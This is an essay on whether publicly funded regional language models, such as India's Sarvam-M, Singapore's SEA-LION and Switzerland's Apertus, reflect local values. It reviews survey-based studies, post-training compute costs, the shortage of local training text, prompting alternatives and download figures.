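If two models from one company can be that far apart, a regional model has to differ from others by a large margin before anyone can attribute the difference to its nationality. But large parts of the map have no models. India, for example, is in the corner for traditional and survival values, and a model there would widen the range of values that models show.

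A model's origin seems to matter more for political questions. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, describes a study by Maarten Buyl and colleagues of how favourably models portray political figures. The portrayals tended to reflect the ideological perspectives of the companies and countries that built the models. This is compatible with The Economist's result, since a Chinese and an American model can give similar answers about divorce and self-expression and still portray a Chinese dissident differently.

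The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes a comparison of which people, companies and countries AI models favour. Its *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) reports clear differences between GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok and DeepSeek. The dashboard builds on the forced-choice method that Khan and colleagues criticized, so these differences may not appear in the models' ordinary answers.

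Some models with similar values come from different countries. In *The culture clash with AI bots*, an interview published by Canada's Smith School of Business, a researcher at the school said that in February 2025 France's Mistral, America's Claude and China's DeepSeek all showed a strong emphasis on following rules, while other models showed more emphasis on independent thought and action.

*Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) brings together several tests of more than 20 Chinese and Western models. Some of the tests compared the models' answers with those of people in China and the United States. Neither group of models did well across cultures. The Western models still leaned towards American views, but Mistral's models matched people in different cultures better than Meta's Llama 3 models did. A regional team's choice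 of base model could therefore matter as much as its own training.

### Questions on which the models agree

In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) asked models from several large companies about the long-term future, how to run an AI laboratory and how to spend charitable money. He found "surprisingly similar preferences" on many of the questions. For example, the models were fairly comfortable with digital minds replacing biological humans, a view that few national surveys would find. They disagreed more about human authority over AI, where Anthropic's models stood out, and about how to enforce a pause in AI development. Gundlach calls the work exploratory. It took about two weeks, and he has not yet tested whether rewording the questions changes the answers.

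An even smaller test gave a more striking result. For *Every AI model has the same “controversial” take on humans* (2026), the comparison site ModelCompare asked 12 models from ten laboratories in three countries, three times each, for their most controversial opinion of people. Of the 35 answers it counted, 29 said that people care more about belonging to a group than about the truth, and every model gave this answer at least once. The site used only one prompt and has an interest in publishing surprising comparisons, but it is hard to imagine 12 people from three countries agreeing so closely.

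Moral dilemmas show a similar pattern. Liu, Gu and colleagues cite a study by Yuan and colleagues of choices between two things that most people think are good. The models, which included Alibaba's Qwen2 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose truth over loyalty 93 percent of the time and long-term over short-term interests 84 percent of the time. They also chose the community over the individual 72 percent of the time, which is surprising for models that score as individualist on other tests. The choice of test affects both how alike the models seem and which way they lean.

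### Does fluency bring local values?

As models get better at Danish, they might also get better at reflecting what Danes think. If so, the large companies would supply some of the missing diversity without a subsidy. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether language ability and cultural alignment improve together in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, using Google's Gemma models and three generations of OpenAI models.

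Rystrøm and colleagues asked each model to imagine surveying some people on a topic and to write down their replies, rather than asking for the model's own opinion. They did not specify which country the people came from. Another model then labelled each reply as for or against. This gave a percentage in favour for each topic, which the researchers compared with the percentages in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. A model matched Denmark well if the topics with high support in its imagined survey also had high support among Danes.

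Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched the local population more closely in all four languages. OpenAI's models showed no such improvement outside English, and in some cases the match got worse. Consistency predicted a close match better than language skills did. Models that gave roughly the same percentages when asked again matched people more closely, though all the models were less consistent than repeated samples of real respondents.

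The measure is fairly blunt because the countries in the study mostly rank the topics alike, with correlations between 0.7 and 0.95. A model could therefore match Denmark well without its values being any more Danish than American. The study also includes no regional models. It does show that developers can't assume a model fluent in a language will also reflect local opinions, an assumption behind much of the marketing of regional models.

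### Six models made for India

The fullest test of regional models comes from India. Agarwal and colleagues compared six models made for Indian users with six general ones: GPT-4o and five open-weight models from Mistral, Meta, Google and the Canadian company Cohere. The Indian-language models had 7 to 24 billion parameters, and five of them were built on other developers' models. Sarvam-M is based on Mistral 3.1, Airavata and Gajendra on Llama 2, Nanda on Llama 3 and Aryabhatta on Gemma. An Indian company seems to have built the sixth, Krutrim-2, from scratch.

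On the values map, which is based on answers to ten questions, none of the 12 models fell in India's corner, whatever the prompt. With ordinary prompts, all six Indian models were farther from India than the United States was.

Changing the prompts helped a little. When Agarwal and colleagues told the models to answer as an average Indian, the general models moved about 20 percent closer to India and the Indian ones only 6 percent. Asking the questions in Hindi moved the Indian models 18 percent closer, but mainly by moving them towards the United States, which lies in the same direction. Sarvam-M did best of the six, and with some prompts its answers were closer to Indian answers than American answers are, but its Mistral base was closer still.

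The second test used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans disagree. On a scale from −1 (as American as possible) to +1 (as Indian as possible), Sarvam-M scored −0.22. Krutrim-2 and Nanda also leaned American. The other three Indian models were close to neutral, and no model leaned clearly towards India.

One question was how much of a danger Iran's government posed to the Middle East and world peace. About 13 percent of Indians and 51 percent of Americans called it a great danger. Llama 3.1, an American model, gave that answer a probability of 97 percent. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, gave it 48 percent, which was much lower but still close to the American public's share and far from the Indian public's.

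### Before and after Indian training

Four of the Indian models can be compared with the general models they came from. The first two columns of figures give the average similarity to Indian and American answers on the 94 opinion questions, where 1 means identical. The last two give the percentage of correct answers on 46 questions about Indian customs (25 percent by guessing) and 29 about Indian etiquette (33 percent by guessing).

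| General model → Indian model | Similarity to Indians | Similarity to Americans | Customs | Etiquette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 81 → 79 | 61 → 35 |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 50 → 53 | 48 → 38 |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 57 → 52 | 36 → 36 |
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 57 → 45 | 36 → 37 |

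The Indian models do better on these figures than the study's headline suggests. All four in the table were more similar to Indian opinion than the models they came from were, and Aryabhatta's similarity more than doubled. Americans and Indians had an average similarity of 0.48 on these questions. Three of the four models scored higher than that, as did Nanda, with 0.54. So the claim that an average American is closer to Indian values than any Indian model is holds on the map but not on the opinion questions.

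However, all four also became more similar to Americans, most likely because they spread their answers over several options, as a population does, while the general models put nearly all their weight on one. This spread raises the similarity to both countries, and even random guessing can score as similar to Indians on this measure. Airavata and Gajendra scored barely above chance on etiquette, so their neutral scores on the opinion questions may come from guessing rather than balance. Scoring random answers on all 94 questions would help to settle this.

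Sarvam-M is a more capable model, and its result is easier to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it leaned further towards American opinion than Mistral 3.1 did, but the difference between the two similarity scores was only 0.11 for Sarvam-M, compared with 0.10 for Mistral 3.1. That increase is too small to show that Indian training made the model more American. The scores are better evidence that the training left Mistral's lean roughly unchanged.

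None of these is a perfect before-and-after comparison. The Indian developers often started from a raw base model, but Agarwal and colleagues compared their models with the finished assistants that Meta, Google and Mistral had made from the same bases. Some of the differences could therefore come from the large companies' post-training.

On customs and etiquette, the Indian training mostly failed to add knowledge and sometimes removed it. In one etiquette question, a guest at a dinner in India passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians would consider disrespectful. Mistral 3.1 answered that this was unacceptable, and Sarvam-M answered that it was fine. Part of Sarvam-M's drop from 61 to 35 percent may be a general loss of ability, because it also did worse than Mistral when the question stated the rule outright, by 14 points on Indian questions and 11 on American ones.

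All 12 models did better on American customs than on Indian ones. GPT-4o, for example, got 98 percent of the American questions right and 85 percent of the Indian ones. But the set had only 20 American questions, and they may have been easier.

Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instructions and replies into Indian languages, and had little text written by Indians. This explanation is plausible because example replies do much to shape a model's stances, and an American answer about duties to one's parents still expresses American views after translation.

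### What happened when Indians wrote with the models

The same researchers also tested whether any of this matters in ordinary use. They recruited 115 people in India, who each wrote short texts about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. One group wrote unaided. The other groups saw suggestions as they typed, from GPT-4o, Sarvam-M, or Sarvam-M with a prompt stating that the user was Indian.

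A program then compared the texts with those of the unaided group. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.559 for people who wrote with GPT-4o and 0.575 for people who wrote with Sarvam-M. Texts written with Sarvam-M, the Indian model, were slightly closer to the unaided writing, but few readers would notice the difference.

When people began to write about a food or a public figure, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were foreign, such as pizza, sushi or Oprah Winfrey. For a festival, it suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs. When told that the user was Indian, it made only Indian first suggestions, but it described them like a travel brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

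The experiment adds little to the evidence on values, because a preference for pizza is not a moral view. It does suggest that foreign text influences the model's ordinary writing as well as its survey answers.

These results may not apply to other countries or to better models. They cover only India, and the models tested were small. Nearly all were cheap adaptations of general models, including Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Agarwal and colleagues reply that the small models are prototypes for larger investments and that developers should find out whether they work before spending more, which is a fair reason to test them. But Sarvam has since trained two models from scratch on subsidized chips, and these could differ from Sarvam-M in either direction.

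### Tests from elsewhere

Yao and colleagues ran a similar comparison in East and Southeast Asia with newer models. Besides general models such as GPT-5.5, they tested five regional ones: LLM-jp and Swallow from Japan, LG's EXAONE and SK Telecom's A.X from South Korea, and SEA-LION from Singapore. They compared the models' answers to questionnaires and everyday dilemmas with those of human participants in each culture.

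The researchers drew random groups of between 20 and 80 percent of a culture's participants and measured how far each group's average values were from those of the whole sample. A model that represented the culture well should come about as close as a random group of its members. None of the three kinds of model they tested (general, regional and specially fine-tuned) came that close. Asking a model to play a member of the culture usually brought it closer on the questionnaires, but a substantial gap remained. Role-play didn't help consistently on the everyday dilemmas.

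The comparison may be a little unfair to the regional models because the test of default answers used the English version of the questionnaires, and few Koreans would write to a Korean model in English. The models answered in the local language only when playing a role, except in Singapore, where they used English throughout.

Yao and colleagues also made 22 country-specific versions of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. They trained each one on about 220 to 2,060 examples from a single source, such as a country's World Values Survey answers. A university could run this sort of project without a grant. It didn't close the gap either, but the training sets were very small, and those based on surveys kept only the most common answer to each question, which left out disagreement among respondents.

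Small-scale tuning can have large effects when the examples contrast sharply. In *DiverValue-Bench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 and Qwen models on pairs of answers, one following a user's stated preferences and the other deliberately ignoring them. The rate at which the models favoured the answer that followed the preferences rose from about 27 percent to between 78 and 89 percent. The result shows that a small team can change what a model aims for, but the preferences concerned qualities such as creativity, fluency and factual accuracy, and the experiment didn't try to change the model's views on religion or the family.

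The most favourable report on regional models comes from Russia. *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ* (Герцен, 2026), an article in the magazine Profil, reports that Russian researchers found that models take on the values of the people who train them, particularly in post-training. GigaChat and YandexGPT, whose makers do this work in Russia, reproduced the Russian context more accurately than foreign models. "Context" could mean opinions, or it could mean knowledge of Russian life, which is easier to acquire.

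The researchers also found that the language of a question affected the answer more than the choice of model did. If that is right, a Russian who writes to a foreign model in Russian already gets much of the benefit of a domestic one. But in 2023, Durmus and colleagues found that an Anthropic model's answers hardly changed when they asked in Russian. Newer models may respond more to language, or the two groups may have asked about different things.

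Results from Arabic models are less encouraging for supporters of regional models. Naous and colleagues, cited by both Chae and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues, found Western biases even in models trained only on Arabic text. One model linked prayer with drinking alcohol. Since these models also used no foreign parameters, the bias must have come from the Arabic text, perhaps because so much of it translates or discusses Western material. The study examined what the models associate with Arab and Western life, not their opinions, but it suggests that a team can pretrain from scratch in its own language and still not get a local outlook.

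### The Seoul study tests knowledge

Chae and colleagues at Seoul National University mainly tested sovereign models on knowledge of their home countries rather than on values. The table gives the percentage of home-country questions that four of the models answered correctly.

| Model | Home language | Its score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | Chinese | 85 | 82 |
| Mistral-123B | French | 95 | 98 |
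| HyperClovaX (Naver) | Korean | 72 | 88 |
| Typhoon (SCBX, Thailand) | Thai | 46 | 73 |

GPT-4o is a harsh standard for Typhoon, a Llama 3 derivative with only 8 billion parameters, but Typhoon also scored slightly lower on the Thai questions than HyperClovaX, a Korean model that got 47 percent. A Nordic model from AI Sweden, a national research centre, did much worse on Norwegian questions than GPT-4o, Mistral-123B and Qwen2-72B. That model is also a Llama 3 derivative, and it was made in Sweden, not Norway.

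Although Naver's HyperClovaX lost to GPT-4o, it beat Mistral-123B and Qwen2-72B by about 15 points on the Korean questions, so training on a large amount of Korean text probably did teach it about Korea. The two derivatives had only a little local training on top of Meta's. Chae and colleagues also tested the models' safety and found that developers of sovereign models had often neglected even basic standards.

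### How much of the evidence concerns public compute?

The studies of regional models differ in what they tested, and only some of them measured values.

| Study | Regional models | How developers made them | Who backed them | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Six for India | Five derivatives, one apparently from scratch | Mostly unstated | Values, knowledge and writing |
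| Yao and colleagues | Five for Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia | Both ways | Public bodies and companies | Values |
| Chae and colleagues | French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Nordic | Both ways | Mostly companies | Knowledge and safety |
| Герцен | GigaChat and YandexGPT | Unstated | Large Russian companies | Values or knowledge |

None of these studies isolates the effect of subsidized compute, because the researchers chose their models by language or country.

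Yao and colleagues come closest to answering this question, because public institutions back three of their five regional models. But AI Singapore built SEA-LION on Qwen, and researchers in Tokyo built Swallow on a model from OpenAI. The third, LLM-jp, comes from a project led by Japan's National Institute of Informatics and is the most likely example of a model trained from scratch with public support. The study draws its conclusions about regional models as a group, so it doesn't show whether LLM-jp represented Japanese values better than the models built on existing ones did.

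The evidence is therefore strongest about the cheapest kind of regional model, a foreign model trained further on a modest amount of local, often translated, text. This training doesn't reliably give the model local values. Supporters of public compute could even cite this as a reason to fund full pretraining.

The limited evidence on models trained from scratch gives little support to the idea that they show different values. Krutrim-2 had a similarity of 0.35 to Indian opinion and 0.46 to American opinion, the same American lean as Sarvam-M. The Arabic-only models also had Western biases. GigaChat and YandexGPT may be exceptions, but the Russian researchers attribute any difference to post-training in Russia.

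Apertus would be a much better test case, because a public supercomputer was essential to it and its developers published the values they intended. Under the Apertus Charter, the model should stay neutral, build consensus and prefer gradual change. If training worked, Apertus should decline to take sides more often than a Llama or Qwen model of similar ability and, when it does recommend something, choose the local and cautious option more often. Comparing its answers with Swiss public opinion, as Agarwal and colleagues did for India, would be the wrong test, because a model could follow the charter and still be no closer to Switzerland than GPT-4o is on the values map.

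## Is computing power what holds these projects back?

A team that wants to give a model different values needs chips, suitable text, people to write and judge answers, and a decision about what the values should be. A government can pay for any of these. Paying for chips makes most sense if the training stage that sets a model's values needs a lot of computing power, or if teams already have everything else.

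### What post-training costs

Few developers publish their computing stage by stage. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, did so for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's fully open family. In its final runs, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct version, which answers without lengthy reasoning, took 1,128,040 GPU hours. A first round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked reasoning used 18,070 of them, and the later post-training stages used 7,128. Post-training's share was therefore

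(18,070 + 7,128) / 1,128,040 = 2.2 percent.

At $2 an hour, that is about $50,000 out of $2.3 million. The share is even lower in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in *EngGPT2* (2026), on an Italian model that its makers call sovereign.

| Model | Total GPU hours | Post-training hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,788,000 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
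| EngGPT2 | 250,000 | 4,000 | 1.6% |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 1,128,000 | 25,200 | 2.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 1,217,000 | 114,600 | 9.4% |

DeepSeek's figure is probably too low, because the company distilled some of the model's reasoning ability from R1, another of its models, and the 5,000 hours presumably leave out R1's training. But hours overstate post-training's share of training compute, because chips are often idle during these stages. EngGPT2's post-training took 1.6 percent of the hours but only 0.6 percent of the operations.

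Olmo 3 Think took more computing because it was trained on problems with checkable answers, generating more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average. This training makes a model better at mathematics and at following instructions, and has little to do with its views on the family. The supervised fine-tuning and preference stages, where Bhatia and colleagues saw stances change, took 1.7 percent of the Instruct version's hours.

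Final runs are only part of the cost. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs used 82 percent of the GPU hours spent on the Olmo 3 family. With experiments and failed runs included, SFT and preference training took about 367,000 GPU hours, or $730,000 at the same price. Large companies also use most of their research computing for experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that final runs made up 10 to 23 percent of research computing at three of them.

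Post-training a frontier model now takes a lot of computing. SemiAnalysis, an analysts' newsletter, reports in *rl environments and rl for science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and improved them by spending more on reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found in small-scale experiments that the best share of computing to devote to reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 percent for one with 680 million. A public team that wants a model with both its own values and frontier-level reasoning would therefore need a great deal of computing for post-training, mostly for the reasoning.

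### The shortage of local text

Agarwal and colleagues found that Indian models did not reflect Indian opinion. They think the main shortage is of text written by the people a model is meant for, especially for pretraining. Most of the Indian models had little local text, apart from translated English instructions, to offset their Western pretraining data. One of the few native Hindi sources was a set of 6,000 WikiHow articles.

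This is a hypothesis, since they didn't test it by training a model on more Indian text. One of their results also counts against it. Aya, from the Canadian company Cohere, had a sizeable, genuinely multilingual training set and still leaned American.

If they are right, the case for large grants looks stronger, because pretraining is the expensive stage. But training on a small amount of text takes little computing. Training a small existing model on 50 billion tokens of Thai, as in the earlier example, would cost about $3,300. According to Lu and colleagues, Singapore's SEA-LION team used about 76,000 GPU hours in total to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 billion more tokens. That is about an eightieth of the Apertus run.

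A team that wants to avoid a foreign base model altogether needs a very large machine. It also needs far more than 50 billion tokens of text, which is about 0.3 percent of what Apertus needed, and most of the rest would have to come from the same web pages that everyone else uses. A team working in Japanese or Arabic, which have far more text than Sinhala or Romansh, could give local writing most of the weight in a full pretraining run. For that team, a large compute grant might achieve something that extra text alone could not.

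Collecting training text can be slow and expensive. The SEA-LION team had to go out and interview people about subjects such as rural farming and migrant workers' lives, because little about them was online. Copyright lawsuits elsewhere had also led owners of text to expect higher prices. In Poland, Interface lists the limited amount of Polish training text among the conditions that shape what the country's AI Factories can do. The start-ups it interviewed valued access to data and local staff as much as free computing.

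### Tuning models to Sri Lankan values

In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Sri Lankan values to three small open-weight models. They surveyed 205 volunteers in Sinhala, Tamil and English about 51 possible values and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed, such as hospitality, modesty and patriotism. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to turn Sri Lankan news stories into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with an explanation of how it supported one of the values, and Google Translate to translate them into Sinhala. They trained the models on 120,000 of these scenarios and 50,000 general Sinhala instructions.

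The test had 1,000 new items in English and Sinhala. Each item had two statements, and the task was to judge whether the first, the second, both or neither was justifiable. The table shows percentages before and after training.

| Model and method | Correct | Correct in Sinhala | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, all parameters | 61 → 86 | 49 → 80 | 18 → 0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, LoRA | 61 → 79 | 49 → 84 | 18 → 1 |
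| Qwen3.5 9B, LoRA | 65 → 74 | 56 → 74 | 14 → 1 |
| Aya Expanse 8B, LoRA | 73 → 57 | 66 → 41 | 0 → 0 |

Much of the improvement came from learning to answer in the required form. Assuming unusable answers were scored as wrong, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model got about 75 percent of its usable answers right both before and after training. The smaller Qwen model did improve, from about 75 to 86 percent, when the team trained all its parameters. Memorization can't explain this gain because the test items differed in format from the training examples, though both covered the same 40 values.

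Aya got much worse, which Muthugala and colleagues attribute to training settings they had not adapted to each model. They leave the effect on the models' general abilities for later work.

The test also seems to measure competence more than values. Google's Gemma 4 31B, with no Sri Lankan training, scored 95 percent, higher than any of the tuned models. Many of the 40 values are popular almost everywhere, and mentioning Sri Lanka in the prompt made little difference. Every training explanation was positive, so the training data included no case in which, for example, respect for authority conflicted with accountability.

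If each of the project's 170,000 examples had 500 tokens, training the smallest model on all of them once would take less than two hours on a single chip. But limited computing kept the team from training all the parameters of the larger models or training them on the data a second time, so a small grant would have helped.

Other attempts at country-specific tuning, such as Yao and colleagues' 22 versions of Qwen, have also had modest results. Tuning can displace other knowledge. Aryabhatta, the one Indian model that improved slightly on Indian customs, scored 8 points lower on American ones than the general model built on the same base.

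The largest shifts came in Liu and colleagues' experiments with Democratic and Republican answers, although the shifts were smaller on topics outside the training data. The two parties' answers conflicted, whereas few people anywhere would argue against hospitality. A team that wants to change a model's values probably needs examples where its public disagrees with the model's current answers.

### Prompting instead of training

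The cheapest alternative is to tell an existing model which country it is dealing with. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested this with 101 World Values Survey questions, 13 countries and four large models. They measured the distance, from 0 to 1, between a model's answer and the spread of answers in the country, and calculated

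gain = distance of the default answer − distance of the prompted answer.

The default was the model's answer in English with no country named. Its average distance from the countries' answers was between 0.31 and 0.37, depending on the model. A single answer can't match a divided public exactly, so no prompt could have reduced the distance to zero.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
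|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country's language only | −0.005 | 0.012 | −0.034 | −0.010 |
| "I am from" the country | 0.007 | 0.038 | −0.007 | 0.018 |
| Answer as if from there | 0.031 | 0.059 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Predict how someone from there would answer | 0.073 | 0.075 | 0.034 | 0.019 |

The best prompt closed about a fifth of the gap for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. It worked well for Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and poorly for Britain, Canada and the United States, where Qwen's answers moved further from public opinion. The models predicted differences in religious belief well, but did much worse on trust in institutions and on democracy.

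Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can't damage the model's other abilities, but it can change whether the model answers. Gemini gave a usable answer to 79 percent of the questions when asked for a prediction and 85 percent when the prompt named no country.

These models also did better than three regional ones. When predicting Indian answers, the Indian model Airavata gained 0.031, while GPT-5.4 gained 0.093 and Gemini gained 0.108. The Arabic model Jais moved slightly away from public opinion in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, while GPT-5.4 gained 0.114. The regional models are far smaller, so these results are better evidence of what a government can get today than of how well regional training works in general.

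However, predicting what Jordanians think is a different task from giving advice that reflects Jordanian values. The prompt closest to ordinary use, in which a user mentions a country, had much less effect. Prompts also had little effect on the smaller models in Agarwal and colleagues' study. On their scale from −1 (American) to +1 (Indian), asking in Hindi moved the Indian models by only 0.06 on average.

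### When to build, adapt or buy

Lu and colleagues, several of whom led SEA-LION or Apertus, warn in their guide for governments that computing is only one of the large expenses. They know the costs at first hand, but they also have some interest in such projects. Experienced engineers are so scarce that losing one lead architect can delay a project by months or years. The guide suggests estimating the budget roughly from the market value of companies that have built a comparable model. This would give a far higher figure than the price of a training run, though a company's value also reflects its customers and prospects.

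The expenses continue after training. The operator has to serve many users at once, protect their data and keep testing the model for misuse. Commercial developers replace their models within months to about a year, so a public model loses users unless someone keeps improving it. The SEA-LION team reduced its largest model from 70 billion to 27 billion parameters because organizations in the region found the bigger one too expensive to run. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a legal chatbot and then shut it down because its advice was unreliable.

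Lu and colleagues don't recommend one route for every country, but their arguments point to fairly clear cases:

- **Buying** suits routine work in a language that commercial models already handle well. It needs little money at the start, but the supplier can change the price, the model or the rules.
- **Adapting** suits a government with local data and limited money or expertise. It keeps control of the finished model and can run it on its own machines.
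- **Building from scratch** suits a government that wants the skills for their own sake, needs to know exactly what went into the model, or can't find a base with an acceptable licence and adequate coverage of its languages.

A government can also combine these routes, for example by buying a model for everyday tasks while it trains staff on small projects. If the only goal is to change a model's values, adapting an existing model is usually the best place to start, because a team can find out cheaply whether its data changes the model's answers before it pays for a full pretraining run.

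### Chips, text, charters or contracts

For a government that mainly wants different values, paying people to write text and preference data has the best experimental support. Bhatia and colleagues shifted a model's stance on immigration with 9,453 pairs of opposing answers. Having people write those pairs would cost about $380,000 at an assumed $20 an answer. The preference training stage for Olmo 3 32B Instruct took 775 GPU hours, or about $1,600. At the same hourly rate, the Apertus run would have cost at least $12 million, enough to buy 600,000 such answers. But supervised fine-tuning tends to exaggerate the majority view, and the base model's leanings probably persist on topics that the examples don't cover.

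A public charter costs little and sets out what the writers and judges should aim for. Without one, the paid writers would decide the model's values themselves. A charter doesn't affect the model until someone turns it into training data or scores, so it is best as the first part of a data project.

Conditions on commercial suppliers could affect models that people already use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 88 percent of the market for business access to language models, according to figures Lu and colleagues cite. A government could require a supplier to publish tests of a model's values, give notice before changing them and let the buyer add its own instructions or fine-tuning. The United States, a large buyer, set such terms in its order on ideological neutrality, but Sri Lanka would have much less leverage. Wedgwood and colleagues' results suggest that a clause requiring a country-specific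 prompt would achieve little by itself.

Extra computing power is the least direct way to change a model's values, and it is most likely to help teams that already have training text, staff and a plan. A few thousand GPU hours would be enough for many of these teams.

### The best case for chips

Some projects did need a large machine. Lu and colleagues report that the arrival of Alps, the Swiss supercomputer, triggered the decision to build Apertus. SEA-LION's developers trained their first models from scratch partly because the original LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use. More permissive licences later let them build on existing models instead. But suppliers can tighten the terms again, and a country that has already trained a model can respond faster if they do.

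Lu and colleagues call the disadvantage of waiting "capability debt". Teams learn to train large models by trying and sometimes failing, so a government that starts late can find it hard to catch up even if chips have become cheaper. Lu and colleagues recommend modest early pilots to keep open the option of training large models later, which supports regular access to a medium-sized machine more than one enormous training run.

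They also expect domestic models to improve a government's bargaining position with foreign suppliers. This is plausible even if the domestic model is worse, because a supplier can't charge as much when the buyer could switch. But the alternative has to be good enough for the work, and an adapted open-weight model may give the government as much leverage as one built from scratch.

Security of supply is a stronger reason to buy chips, though more for running models than for training them. In a war or trade dispute, a ministry can use a downloaded model only if it has machines to run it on. The model would still have its original developer's leanings, so this benefit is largely separate from diversity of values.

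Computing power may influence a model's values most when it is used to have models write training data. Olmo 3's developers used about 4.9 million GPU hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate and filter examples for post-training. That is more than three times the hours used in all their final training runs, although Frontier's chips are slower. With a similar grant of computing time, a European or Indian team could have its own model write these examples instead of using text from GPT-4 or Qwen. The team would first need a model good enough to write them and people to decide which answers to keep.

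## Do publicly trained models influence users or the large labs?

A publicly trained model can change the values people encounter in AI if they use it or if the companies behind more popular models copy something from it. Its users are fairly easy to look for, but copying is harder to trace because the large labs publish little about their training.

### Downloads

The usual measure of use is downloads from Hugging Face. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), by the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, gives totals for Alibaba, Google and Meta up to mid-August. In the table below, the Allen Institute's total comes from Lambert and Brand, Apertus's from Swissinfo, and EuroLLM's from utter-project's *Model Card for EuroLLM-22B*, the developers' own page for the model.

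| Models | Downloads | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 2,045 million | January to mid-August 2026 | 273 million |
| Google | 418 million | January to mid-August 2026 | 56 million |
| Meta | 227 million | January to mid-August 2026 | 30 million |
| Allen Institute, mainly OLMo | 14.8 million | August 2025 to March 2026 | 1.9 million |
| Apertus | 4 million | September 2025 to September 2026 | 0.3 million |
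| EuroLLM-22B, base version | 2,517 | One month in 2026 | 2,517 |

At these rates, Qwen gets as many downloads in 11 hours as Apertus got in its first year. The comparison is a little unfair to Apertus, because Alibaba has published more than 460 models, many of them small enough to run on a laptop. By Lambert and Brand's count, the tenth most downloaded model with 50 to 100 billion parameters had 3.4 million downloads by May 2026. Apertus would be close to that if everyone had chosen its 70-billion-parameter version, but most people probably chose the smaller one, and the tenth most downloaded model in the smaller version's size class had 30 million. The EuroLLM figure also leaves out the model's chat version, which has its own page.

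Apertus is still far from obscure. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report, 85.6 percent of the models on the site have had fewer than 200 downloads in total.

A new, large model can still get few downloads. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, lists two released on 4 September 2026. GLM-5.3, from China's Zhipu AI, soon had 410,100 downloads, while K2-Horizon, from the Abu Dhabi institute behind K2-V2, had 1,200. GLM-5.3 was also the stronger model, scoring 48.6 on the Artificial Analysis index to K2-Horizon's 37.8.

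Download counts can overstate how much people use a model, though. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for a particular file, usually a small settings file, even if the request only checks that the file exists. A test server that checks 50 times a day would add 1,500 downloads a month without anyone using the model. Longpre and colleagues report that automatic tests run by the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, kept fetching an old Meta model that hardly anyone used.

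Download counts can also be far too low. A ministry that installs a model once for 10,000 employees adds one download, and cloud companies often keep their own copies. In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Nathan Lambert calls downloads "a very noisy metric" but the best one available. The errors would have to be enormous, and almost all in one direction, to explain the 800-fold gap between Qwen and Apertus.

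### Who uses Apertus, and for what?

Most people use AI through a website or an app and never download a model. Public AI, which hosts Apertus for users around the world, said at the model's launch that it had set aside more than 115,000 GPU hours to host it. That is about 13 chips running for a year. A month later, OpenAI said that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 outside organizations running Apertus. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, told the Swiss IT company ti&m that nobody can track its use completely. He listed the canton of Ticino, which has put it into regular service, and pilot projects at the Federal Supreme Court and the City of Zurich. Universities use it too. Schools seem to be missing from the list, and Estonia chose a commercial product, OpenAI's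 ChatGPT Edu, for its secondary schools in 2025.

Some firms have tried Apertus but not adopted it. Liip, the agency that tested it for a Zurich city chatbot, told Swissinfo that it hadn't yet used the model for a client, mainly because its answers didn't stick closely enough to the sources it was given.

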